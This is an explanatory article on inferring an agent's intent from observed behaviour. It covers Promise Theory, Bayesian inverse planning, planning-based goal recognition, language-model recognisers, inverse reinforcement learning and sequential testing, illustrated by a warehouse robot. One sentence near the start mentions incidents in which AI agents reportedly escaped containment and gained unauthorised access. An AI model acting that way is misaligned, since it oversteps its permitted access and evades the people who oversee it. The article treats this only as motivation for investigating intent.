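# Inferring an agent's intent from observed behaviour when no explicit promise is given

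## Intent, promises and observed behaviour

Intent inference is the attempt to work out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. People do this all the time with each other and with animals, mostly without noticing. Computer scientists have formalised the problem, and philosophers have long disagreed about what an intention is. Inference is difficult when the agent has not declared its aim, because the observer has little to go on except its behaviour.

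The plainest wording of that case comes from Promise Theory, a framework for describing systems of independent parts, which Mark Burgess first devised to model CFEngine, a program for running data centres. In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess (2026) asks whether someone who watches another agent over time could infer the intention behind its behaviour "in the absence of a promise", and whether the observer could establish that a promise is a deliberate deception. He has in mind people and also animals, such as the harmless insect that passes for a poisonous one. The paper gives the probability theory that an answer would need but does not work through a case.

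Researchers in artificial intelligence study a more constrained version of this problem, called goal recognition. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) notes that it is also commonly called plan recognition or intention recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the task as ranking a set of candidate goals, or giving each a probability, based on an ordered but incomplete list of an agent's actions. In Burgess's question, the observer is not given a set of candidate goals.

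Many people and machines need to infer what another agent intends. A pedestrian at the kerb guesses whether a driver means to stop, and a robot on a crowded pavement guesses which way the pedestrian will step. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, hold that effective interaction depends on understanding what other agents believe and intend, and they design an observer that seeks informative evidence instead of waiting for it. People who assess AI systems face the problem after something has gone wrong. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from recent incidents in which AI agents reportedly escaped their containment and gained unauthorised access. Such an agent is a black box that fills in details its instructions left open, so an investigator trying to establish its intent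 may have little evidence besides the record of what it did.

### A robot leaves a junction

Suppose an observer in a warehouse watches a delivery robot leave a junction and wants to work out whether it is going to a charger or a loading dock. The robot has not lit a sign or sent the observer a message to announce its destination.

The robot is an agent, meaning anything whose own internal processes at least partly determine its behaviour. *Promise Theory* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) applies the word to people, animals, plants and machines, and leaves the boundary of an agent to the modeller. A car can be one agent or a collection of parts that work together. Similarly, the intent belongs to the robot alone if the modeller treats the machine as the agent, but to the robot and its dispatching software together if the modeller includes both. Burgess finds the same difficulty in attributing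 intent to AI agents, which typically consist of a coordinating program, a language model from one supplier and tools from others. An investigator might find a single culprit after an incident, but Burgess thinks it more likely that the intent will have arisen across several parts.

The observer sees a series of events. Bergstra and Burgess define an event as a discrete change that someone observes or samples, so it depends on the observer as well as on the thing observed. An observer who glances at the robot every ten seconds can miss a two-second hesitation. In time order, the events form a trajectory, which is the observer's record of the robot's successive situations and what it did in each.

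The trajectory comes from a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The policy may be partly random. It may also depend on hidden variables, which are quantities inside the agent that shape its behaviour and that the observer cannot see. Examples are the charge left in the robot's battery and its map of the building, which may be wrong. Burgess treats it as normal that outsiders cannot observe an agent's interior variables unless the agent explicitly promises their values. A battery gauge on the robot's lid would be such a promise, but this robot has none.

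### What counts as intent

Burgess defines intent as a "persistent and coherent behavioural bias" which shows up as a stable probability distribution over times much longer than a single observed event. Suppose someone recorded which way the robot went at every visit to the junction. If it chose at random, it would go each way about equally often, so the distribution would be flat and show no bias. If it went to the dock much more often, week after week, that lasting bias would be the intent. A bias that came and went without pattern would not count as intent.

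Intent in this sense doesn't require a mind, and Burgess says explicitly that the term is not only for humans or higher animals. This definition has the advantage that an observer could in principle measure intent by counting, but it is very broad. Bergstra and Burgess include a river in flood that cuts a new route to the sea among their examples of "intended" behaviour, and a robot with a worn wheel that always drags it to the left would also have a persistent bias. Distinguishing these cases from behaviour with a real aim requires further tests.

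A definition based on long runs also fits a single trip badly, because one departure from the junction does not give a distribution. Another paper from the same year, *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026), defines intent as the selection of one course of action among several possible ones, where the outcome satisfies certain constraints. This suits a single trip much better. The two definitions are partly compatible, since an agent that keeps selecting by the same criterion will produce a stable bias in the logbook. But a stable bias does not prove selection, because the worn wheel produces one without selecting anything.

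In everyday speech, an intention is an aim or plan that a person has in mind, whether or not they have acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. Most philosophers since Donald Davidson have treated the first as a mental state and explained the other two in terms of it. Davidson's reason was the case of "pure intending", such as when someone intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. That person already has an intention in the ordinary sense, but not yet on Burgess's behavioural definition, and an observer would have nothing to observe. A minority who follow Elizabeth Anscombe reply that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, though they allow that the progress may be too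 slight to notice.

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a version of the mental-state view that is more useful to an observer. He treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time and with other people (Bratman 1987). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intention on this account involves commitment and is more than the strongest desire of the moment. If that is right, watching an agent for longer should make its intent easier to infer. An agent with a plan leaves some details for later but tends to stick to its chosen end, so its early steps help predict its later ones.

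Promise Theory's earlier definition of intent was closer to the everyday sense. *A static theory of promises* (2008) defines a current intention as a description of a behaviour or goal that the agent contemplates and would prefer to see realised, and only the agent knows of it: "There are no witnesses." Under that definition intent is a private cause and behaviour can only be a clue to it, whereas under the 2026 definition intent is a regularity in the behaviour, so enough observation would amount to measuring it. Both definitions concern the outcome towards which the robot's behaviour tends, so under either one the observer still needs to work out what that outcome is.

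### Promises, made and supposed

When no explicit promise is given, the observer has no declared intention to work from. Bergstra and Burgess describe a promise as "an announcement of fact or behaviour by a promiser about itself", made to one or more promisees, possibly in front of witnesses. Its body specifies both the kind of thing on offer and the amount, such as travelling to work (the kind) on Mondays and Fridays (the amount). An agent makes a promise whenever it makes an intention public, even through a leak. No agent can make a promise about another agent's behaviour. The term also carries less moral weight than in ordinary talk. Burgess insists that a promise is a declaration of intention, which may be inaccurate, and not a guarantee or an obligation.

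Whether a promise is absent depends on what counts as a promise. Burgess counts the shape and position of a door handle as a promise that the handle will open the door. By that standard, the robot's cargo tray counts as a promise that it carries goods, and hardly any agent is ever without promises. Bergstra and Burgess avoid this problem by considering only explicit promises from an identifiable promiser, unless they state otherwise. In that stricter sense, the robot has promised nothing about this trip.

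When there is a promise, other agents can assess it, each deciding whether it was "kept" or "not kept". Bergstra and Burgess make an assessment depend on a start time, an end time and a set of impressions, which may be careful measurements or hearsay. Two agents can therefore disagree without either being mistaken. In Bergstra and Burgess's example, a menu promises that a pizza will be spicy, and Alice finds it spicy but Bob does not.

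The most important case for the robot is one where a system behaves as though it were keeping a promise that the observer never received. The system may have made the promise to somebody else, as when the robot reports its destination to the dispatcher but not to a bystander, or it may have made no promise at all. Bergstra and Burgess argue that the difference does not matter to the observer, who may explain the behaviour by hypothetical promises. They call these inferred promises, meaning one or more promises that an agent infers because they fit its assessment of what it saw over some interval. Scientists do much the same when they infer laws of nature from observations.

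As the words "one or more" imply, several promises may fit the same behaviour equally well. Bergstra and Burgess conclude that the observer cannot know that its hypothesis is correct and "can only accumulate evidence to support the hypothesis". Asking the agent does not remove this limit, because the agent's explanation is another promise, which may be inaccurate.

### Bayes' rule

Accumulating evidence has a standard arithmetic, and Burgess adopts it. Bayes' rule states how far an observer should change a degree of belief after seeing something new. Write H for a hypothesis, such as "the robot is going to the dock", and e for an event, such as a turn to the left. Then

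P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e)

where the upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the event. P(e | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the probability of the event whichever hypothesis is true, and the result, P(H | e), is the posterior. In words, a hypothesis gains to the extent that it made the event more probable than it was overall.

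Burgess substitutes a promise for the hypothesis H in Bayes' rule, which then gives the probability that an agent has made that promise, given what it has just done. If the observer knows the agent, the prior is 1 if the agent made the promise and 0 if it did not. For a stranger, the prior is a guess about how many agents of that kind have made such a promise, and it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. No event can change a prior of exactly 1 or 0, so inference is useful only when the agent is a stranger or the observer admits some doubt.

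With two rival hypotheses it is often easier to work in odds. Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for the other removes P(e), and leaves

P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = [P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is under H₁ than under H₂. These posterior odds become the prior odds for the next event. The likelihood of each new event must account for the earlier ones, as it does in Burgess's formula for repeated updating. A robot that has just turned left will probably still be heading left a second later whatever its destination, so counting the two observations as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

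Bergstra and Burgess's story about a vending machine illustrates the rule, using numbers invented here. The machine gives out a chocolate bar for a coin of a certain weight. A thief who does not know this thinks it probably responds to size, and puts the odds at 3 to 1 for size over weight. Watching customers use real coins does not change these odds, because real coins have the right size and weight, so the likelihood ratio is 1 every time. The thief then tries a metal disc of the right size but the wrong weight, and gets nothing. If the machine responded to size, it would refuse the disc only about 5 times in 100, because of a jam; if it responded to weight, it would refuse about 95 times in 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19 in favour of weight, which moves the odds from 3 to 1 for size to 19 to 3, or roughly 6 to 1, for weight.

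That gives a probability of 86 per cent for weight, but only if size and weight are the sole possibilities. Bergstra and Burgess point out that the machine might analyse the metal of the coin along with its size and other features. Such a machine would probably have refused the disc too, so the refusal, though good evidence against size alone, was almost no evidence for weight over metal. A thief who had never thought of metal would not have noticed this limitation.

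Burgess holds that a single event that seems to fulfil a promise nobody gave is no evidence of actual intent, although enough repetitions might be evidence of an "effective intention" or of an inherited bias. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, one event shifts the odds whenever the hypotheses give it different probabilities. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of intent. If intent is a stable distribution, one event cannot show it, but if intent is the selection of a destination for this trip, one turn can already favour the dock over the charger.

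Bayes' rule alone cannot determine how strongly to favour the dock over the charger. The prior might come from records of where such robots usually go at that hour. The likelihoods require an account of how a robot would move if it were heading for each destination.

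## From a trajectory to a probability for each goal

Once an observer has an account of how an agent would move towards each possible goal, turning a trajectory into probabilities is a matter of arithmetic. The observer lists the candidate goals, which for the warehouse robot are the dock and the charger. For each goal, the observer works out how probable each recorded action would be if the robot were pursuing it, and multiplies those probabilities along the trajectory. The observer then weights each product by the goal's prior and divides by the total, so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1. Written out, the probability of a goal g after T steps is

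P(g | trajectory) = P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g) / Z

Here s₁ is the robot's situation at the first step, a₁ is the action it took there, and so on up to step T. Z is the sum of the same product over all the candidate goals.

Each action's probability is conditional on the situation the robot had already reached, so multiplying these probabilities does not count evidence twice. This holds only if the situation includes everything that affects the next action, such as the robot's heading and speed as well as its position.

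Cognitive scientists call the method Bayesian inverse planning. A planner works out which actions would reach a goal, and the observer reverses this process by inferring which goal would have led a planner to choose the observed actions.

### How a noisily rational agent chooses

The formula needs a probability for each action under each goal. The usual rule is that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always:

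P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value)

The value of an action is how well an agent with that goal would do if it took the action and then carried on sensibly. In navigation this is usually the negative of the length of the remaining trip, so shorter trips have higher values. To get probabilities, the observer calculates exp(β × value) for every action available at that point and divides each result by the sum of them all.

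The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose turning left at the junction makes a trip to the dock one unit shorter than turning right. A robot bound for the dock then turns left with odds of exp(β) to 1. If β is 0, it turns at random. If β is about 0.85, the odds are 7 to 3, and if β is 3, they are about 20 to 1. Larger mistakes are rarer. With β at 0.85, the robot takes a wrong turn 30 per cent of the time if the mistake adds one unit to the trip, and 16 per cent of the time if it adds two. Because β multiplies the difference in trip length, its size depends on the units, and a value fitted to seconds cannot be reused for metres.

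Suppose that wherever the routes to the dock and the charger differ, the robot steps towards its real destination with probability 0.7 and towards the other with probability 0.3. A step towards the dock then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the dock. Starting from even odds, one such step raises the probability of the dock to 0.7. Three such steps give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.927. Five give odds of about 69 to 1, a probability of 0.986.

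A step towards the charger multiplies the odds of the dock by 3/7, cancelling one step towards the dock. Four steps towards the dock and one towards the charger, in any order, leave the dock's probability at 0.927. The result also depends on the prior. If, according to past records, robots leaving this junction go to the charger three times out of four, then three steps towards the dock give the dock a probability of only 0.81.

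If both routes begin with the same corridor, each step along it is equally probable under both goals, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The observer learns nothing about the robot's goal from those steps, however long the corridor is. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of points at which the candidate goals lead to different actions.

### The method and human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's conclusions about a moving figure match this calculation. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot cross a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The experimenters told them the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.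 The experimenters compared the average ratings for 99 animations with the probabilities from the formula, taking distance as the cost.

In the animations with a solid wall, an alien that went round it could have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap, an alien bound for B could have taken a short cut through it. People who saw the alien go round instead immediately rated B less likely, before the alien reached the point where the routes round the wall to A and B split. The formula also lowers a goal's probability when the agent passes up an action that the goal would have made attractive.

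In the best-fitting version of the model, the alien could occasionally change its goal. This version had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. However, a crude rule based only on the alien's latest move reached 0.96, because on most of the paths that move made the goal clear. The rule failed where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. In those cases it gave A and B about equal ratings, while people who had seen the alien avoid the gap rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The first experiment's evidence for the full calculation over the crude rule therefore comes from a fairly small group of animations.

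In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The correlation with people's judgments was 0.95 for the model with changeable goals, 0.91 for the latest-move rule, and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model, because it had to give the same answer for every point on a path.

These correlations measure agreement with people, so they are evidence about human psychology and only indirectly about accuracy. The task was also easier than Burgess's because the participants knew that the alien had a goal and which goals were possible, and the model assumed that the alien could see the whole maze.

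### Getting the likelihoods from a planner

In a small maze, a program can work out the value of every action in every square. A delivery network with dozens of parcels and trucks has too many possible situations for this to be practical. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner instead used ordinary planning programs, which find an efficient sequence of actions to reach a given goal without tabulating every situation.

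Ramírez and Geffner's first version, described in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), assumes that the agent always follows a lowest-cost plan. A goal remains a candidate only if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the right order, perhaps with unseen actions in between. To check this, a planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal, first without requiring the observed actions and then with them required in that order. If the two costs are equal, the goal remains a candidate.

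In one of their examples, an agent wants to restack a pile of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E, and pick up T from the table. Only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 moves by a plan that includes all three actions, so the observer rules out "year" and "yeast".

This test amounts to giving β an infinite value. A single wasted move can eliminate the true goal, and an agent that dawdles enough will eliminate every candidate. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the test with a probability. For each goal G and observed actions O, a planner now finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes O, written c(G, O), and of the cheapest plan that does not, written c(G, not O). The likelihood of the observations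 is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

If the observed actions are on the agent's best route to G, the difference in brackets is negative and the likelihood is above one half. If they are a detour, the difference is positive and the likelihood falls towards zero, but never reaches it.

In the paper's main illustration, an agent on an 11 by 11 grid wanders towards E, one of six goals, by a route that is not the shortest to any of them, so the 2009 test would have eliminated all six. After six moves, the lowest-cost plan for goal A that includes those moves costs about 11.2, against 8.1 for the lowest-cost plan that does not, a difference of 3.2. For goal C the difference is only 0.8. If β is 1, for example, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is more than seven times as probable as A if their priors are equal. By the eleventh move, E is clearly the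 most probable goal.

Ramírez and Geffner use a simpler case to show why the observed route is compared with the best plan that avoids it, rather than with the best plan overall. An agent can move only up, down or sideways, and its first move is up. Goal M is directly above it, goal L is above and to the left, and goal R is above and to the right. Each goal can be reached by a shortest route that starts with a move up. But an agent bound for L or R could also have started sideways without lengthening its route, whereas an agent bound for M would have needed a detour to start any other way. The move up was therefore more probable if the goal was M, so Bayes' rule raises M's probability relative to L and R. Comparing with the best plan overall would have scored the three goals equally.

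The formula can be inaccurate when several plans are equally good, because it compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the likelihood should be about one quarter, but the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation that works best when better plans are much more likely than worse ones.

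The quality of the planner also matters, because the method depends on the difference between two plan costs, and an error in either one can be larger than that difference. In a set of word puzzles with 20 candidate words and only a tenth of the actions visible, a planner guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan always ranked the true word first or joint first, although on average six words shared first place. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but never ranked the true word first.

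Using a difference assumes something about the agent. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* instead divides the lowest cost of reaching a goal by the lowest cost of reaching it with the observed actions included. Two wasted moves count heavily against a goal 4 moves away (a ratio of 0.67) but hardly at all against one 40 moves away (0.95). The ratio seems right for a person who cares little about a small detour on a long trip, but not for a machine that computes its route exactly.

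Landmark counting avoids most of the planning. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* explains this method, which Pereira and colleagues developed, and defines a landmark for a goal as an action that every agent pursuing the goal must perform. If the only way into the loading dock is through a roller door, passing the door is a landmark for the dock. A goal's score is the fraction of its landmarks that the observer has seen, and the method selects the goal with the highest score. A program can find approximate landmarks in advance, so each new observation takes very little computation. However, the score is not a probability, and actions that are not landmarks don't affect it, so a robot that moves away from the roller door doesn't lower the dock's score.

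### Recognisers that learn

All these methods need a formal description of the agent's world and a rule for how it acts. A language model might supply both from what it has learned about the world. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests this idea on four models without training them for the task. Each model received a formal description of a planning problem, the list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. It had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and then explain its answer. The problems came from four domains, including block stacking and parcel delivery, and had about 14 candidate goals on average. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the highest score.

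| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions seen | Correct with all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no usable answer. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, appeared to beat landmark counting when evidence was scarce, partly because it named more goals. With a tenth of the actions visible, it ranked an average of 4.9 goals joint first, against 1.3 for landmark counting. After adjusting for the number of goals named, landmark counting scored higher, at 39 per cent against 28 per cent.

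GPT-4o did no better after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it. In Bayesian terms, it had a usable prior but hardly updated it. The study's explanation is that such a model knows the domain but cannot combine a growing series of observations. The amount of reasoning may also have mattered. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so only reasoning done before the answer could improve the scores. GPT-OSS-20B produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The study did not test whether asking for the reasoning first would close the gap.

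A different approach is to learn how the particular agent behaves. Suppose a person can walk to a grocery shop by going north then east, or east then north. The two routes are equally long, but this person always goes north first because that way leads through a park. The person can also reach the office by setting off east. If they do set off east, an observer who assumes only that people take short routes cannot tell whether they are going to the shop or the office, but one who knows their habit will guess the office. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) use this example in *GRAIL* to argue that recognisers should not treat every departure from an ideal route as noise.

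GRAIL trains one policy per candidate goal to imitate recorded trajectories for that goal, including their quirks. When a new partial trajectory arrives, GRAIL compares each action with the one each policy would have taken and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. This simpler score replaces the product of probabilities in the formula, so GRAIL gives a best guess without a calibrated probability.

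Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on a small grid world and a simulated robot arm. They reported F1-scores, which count both missed goals and false identifications and have a maximum of 1. On the grid, they reproduced the park problem with two goals and a fixed preference among equally short routes. With 20 to 40 per cent of the path visible, every version of GRAIL scored 1.0, while a rival method that learns the value of each action for an ideal agent scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When the agent made needless turns before each action, and there were six goals with 30 per cent of the path visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and the rival scored 0.57. When the agent took the shortest path and there were only two goals, the rival did slightly better, scoring 1.0 to that version's 0.93.

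So learning an agent's habits helps when those habits are strong, but the test was favourable to GRAIL. The new trajectories came from the same artificial source as the training examples, so GRAIL was in effect tested on the agent it had been trained on. Each training example also had to be labelled with its goal. An observer who has watched the warehouse robot for months could do this by noting where each trip ended, but someone seeing a robot for the first time would have no past trips to label.

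### From a list of goals to a reward function

A reward function assigns a numerical score to each outcome or step. Because the score may depend on the route as well as the end, a reward function can express a liking for parks, which a list of destinations cannot. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns how to act.

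Goal recognition is a special case of this. "Heading for the dock" corresponds to a reward function that charges one unit for every step until the robot reaches the dock and nothing afterwards, which is how Baker and colleagues represented their aliens' goals. Each candidate goal is one such function. Inverse reinforcement learning extends the search from that short list to a whole family of functions, usually an infinite one, and Bayes' rule applies as before:

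P(reward function | trajectory) is proportional to P(trajectory | reward function) × P(reward function)

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a perfectly rational agent whose whole policy the observer knows, and asked which reward functions would make that policy the best one. The answer is a set of inequalities, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In every situation, the policy's action must lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A situation's value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each inequality rules out some reward functions, but many remain, including one that gives zero reward everywhere and so makes every policy equally good.

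Real agents are not perfectly rational, and a method that demands perfection has the same weakness as the 2009 test for goals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put noise back in. They were modelling how people drive, from data that was itself imperfect. Their method describes each route by its features, such as its length or the number of turns, and gives each feature a weight. The reward of a route is the weighted sum of its features. If actions have predictable effects, the probability of a route is

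P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes. This is the noisily rational rule applied to whole routes instead of single actions, with β absorbed into the weights. The observer looks for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. At those weights, the model's average for each feature equals the average in the data. Many probability distributions would match those averages, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread out and so assumes the least beyond what the data show.

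Suppose the robot can reach the dock by a 40-metre route through a busy aisle or a 50-metre route that avoids it, and takes the longer route on 8 trips out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so the longer route's reward must be higher by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. The robot therefore behaves as if avoiding the aisle were worth more than saving 10 metres. These trips determine only the difference between the two rewards. The observer would need trips with other combinations of length and crowding to separate the weight on distance from the weight on the aisle.

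The observer can use these learned preferences to compute the likelihoods for goal recognition. Ziebart and colleagues describe inferring a driver's destination from the first part of a trip as one of the main uses of their method. Unlike GRAIL's imitation policies, the learned weights can apply to roads the driver has never taken, as long as the driver's preferences stay the same.

A model can reproduce an agent's behaviour well without having found its real reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is good enough for training a robot to drive, but a close fit to a driver's behaviour doesn't prove that an observer has correctly inferred what the driver was trying to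 do.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, even if the true goal is missing from the list. In that case, a wrong goal can get a probability close to 1.

Suppose the robot is going to a repair bay that the observer does not know about. It goes straight on at five points in a row where a robot bound for the dock would normally turn left and one bound for the charger would normally turn right. If going straight on has a probability of 0.10 under the dock hypothesis and 0.05 under the charger hypothesis, each step doubles the odds in favour of the dock. Five steps take the odds from even to 32 to 1, and the observer concludes with 97 per cent confidence that the robot is going to the dock.

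The numbers before the division show that both goals fit the robot's steps poorly, but the final percentage does not. A robot going to the dock would go straight on five times in a row only once in 100,000 trips, and one going to the charger would do so even less often. One remedy is to add a "something else" hypothesis, under which the robot is equally likely to go left, right or straight on. Even if the observer gives it a prior of 1 per cent and splits the rest equally between the dock and the charger, this hypothesis ends up at 89 per cent after the five steps. The observer then knows that the list of goals is probably wrong, but not what to add to it.

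An observer can also miss a whole type of goal. In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, the fixed-goal model fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model in which goals could change. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as a mistake, so it fitted best with a lower β, which means a more erratic alien. An observer who estimates β from the data can likewise judge an agent careless when it is carefully pursuing a goal the observer has not considered.

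Baker and colleagues' third experiment showed this failure much more clearly. Twenty-three people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some cases all the paths passed through the same out-of-the-way square, suggesting that the alien meant to stop there. A model that allowed for one stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with people's predictions. The model with a single fixed goal always predicted the most direct route and had almost no correlation with people's predictions (−0.03).

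Making the list longer creates the opposite problem, because an observer can explain any path perfectly by adding enough stops. Bayes' rule limits this if goals with more parts have lower priors, since an extra stop must then make the path probable enough to outweigh the lower prior. In the experiment, people believed more strongly in a stop when the detour was longer and when the alien made it from more starting points, while a single small deviation persuaded hardly anyone.

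Newer systems try to generate the list of possible goals themselves. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) use a video and language model to propose goals in ordinary words, such as making coffee or heating water for tea, from a video of a person. A second, separately trained copy of the model then chooses among the best five. The system reached up to 80 per cent accuracy on two benchmarks, which the team reports as level with human performance. It does not need a fixed list, a requirement that Elhadad and colleagues name as GRAIL's first limitation, but the second model still cannot choose a goal that the first one failed to propose. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person in the video is not trying to deceive anyone or do something impossible.

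## How long to watch, and how to notice a change of intent

Even with the right goals on the list, an observer needs enough evidence to choose between them. How long that takes depends mainly on how differently the goals make the agent act.

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and it is convenient to keep the evidence as a running total of natural logarithms, measured in nats. With the step probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 used earlier, a step towards the dock adds ln(7/3), or 0.847 nats, to the case for the dock. A step towards the charger subtracts the same amount. A robot bound for the dock takes the first kind of step 70 per cent of the time, so its average contribution per step is

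0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339 nats

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define it for any two probability distributions. If H₁ is true and H₂ is its rival, then

D(H₁ ‖ H₂) = the sum, over every possible observation x, of P(x | H₁) × ln[P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₂)]

The divergence is never negative, so on average the evidence moves towards the true hypothesis. It is zero only when both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as they do in a corridor that both routes share.

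Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to ln 99, or 4.595 nats. Dividing by 0.339 gives about 14 informative steps, starting from even odds. If the robot is so erratic that the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, each step contributes only 0.020 nats on average, and reaching the same odds takes about 229 steps. Cutting the gap between the two probabilities to a quarter has therefore made the watching time about seventeen times as long. For small gaps, the time needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

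The number of steps to watch depends much less on the prior and the required confidence than on how differently the agent would behave under each intent. If a step toward the dock has probability 0.7 when the agent is heading there and 0.3 when it isn't, requiring odds ten times stronger adds about 7 steps, and starting from a prior of 3 to 1 against the dock adds about 3.

The divergence can also depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a robot bound for the dock turns left 90 per cent of the time, while one bound for the charger turns left half the time. An observer needs about 12 or 13 turns to establish that a robot is going to the dock, but only 9 to establish that it is going to the charger, because right turns are strong evidence against the dock.

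An observer with several sensors can add up the evidence from each. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives the general rule. Each source contributes, on average, its expected number of looks times its divergence per look, and the average total evidence is the sum of these contributions. The rule holds even if the observer uses earlier results to decide where to look next. If the robot's turns give 0.339 nats per look and its speed gives 0.020, one look at a turn provides as much evidence on average as about 17 looks at the speed.

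### When to stop watching

These figures are averages, and an observer does not know in advance whether a trip will be a clear one. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, the observer stops when the evidence is strong enough. The observer updates the running total after each step, decides on the dock if the total reaches an upper threshold or the charger if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise watches another step. With thresholds at plus and minus 4.595 nats, the observer is right about 99 per cent of the time, whichever destination is the true one.

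In the warehouse, this means waiting until the robot has taken six more steps in one direction than in the other. A lead of five gives odds of only 69 to 1, and a lead of six gives 161 to 1. Because the test overshoots its threshold, it takes 15 steps on average rather than the 14 given by simple division. *Wald-Kernel* (2015) explains that the simple division assumes each observation adds little evidence compared with the thresholds, so that the total stops almost exactly on one of them. Individual trips vary widely, with about 12 per cent of robots bound for the dock reaching a lead of six in their first six steps and a few taking more than 30.

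An observer who fixed the number of steps beforehand and went with the majority would need 31 steps to keep the error rate below 1 per cent. Wald's test halves that number on average by stopping early on clear trips. For given error rates, no other test needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

That result depends on the observations being independent once the intent is given. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that without this assumption, the test with two fixed likelihood-ratio thresholds is generally no longer the best. Treating dependent steps as independent also exaggerates the evidence. If the robot makes one decision for every two steps, an observer who counts each step separately squares the true likelihood ratio, so reported odds of 99 to 1 should be about 10 to 1.

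An observer can safely stop early only with a test designed for it. An ordinary significance test limits the risk of a false alarm from one look at the data, and each further look adds to that risk. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in monitoring automated judges that score the output of language models. A standard test on the most recent data, repeated continuously, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of streams in one dataset and 67 per cent in another, although nothing had changed in any of them. Likelihood ratios do not have this problem. If the robot is going to the charger, the likelihood ratio in favour of the dock has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the observer watches and however often they check. Balsubramani proves a general form of this guarantee.

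### Sampling and clocks

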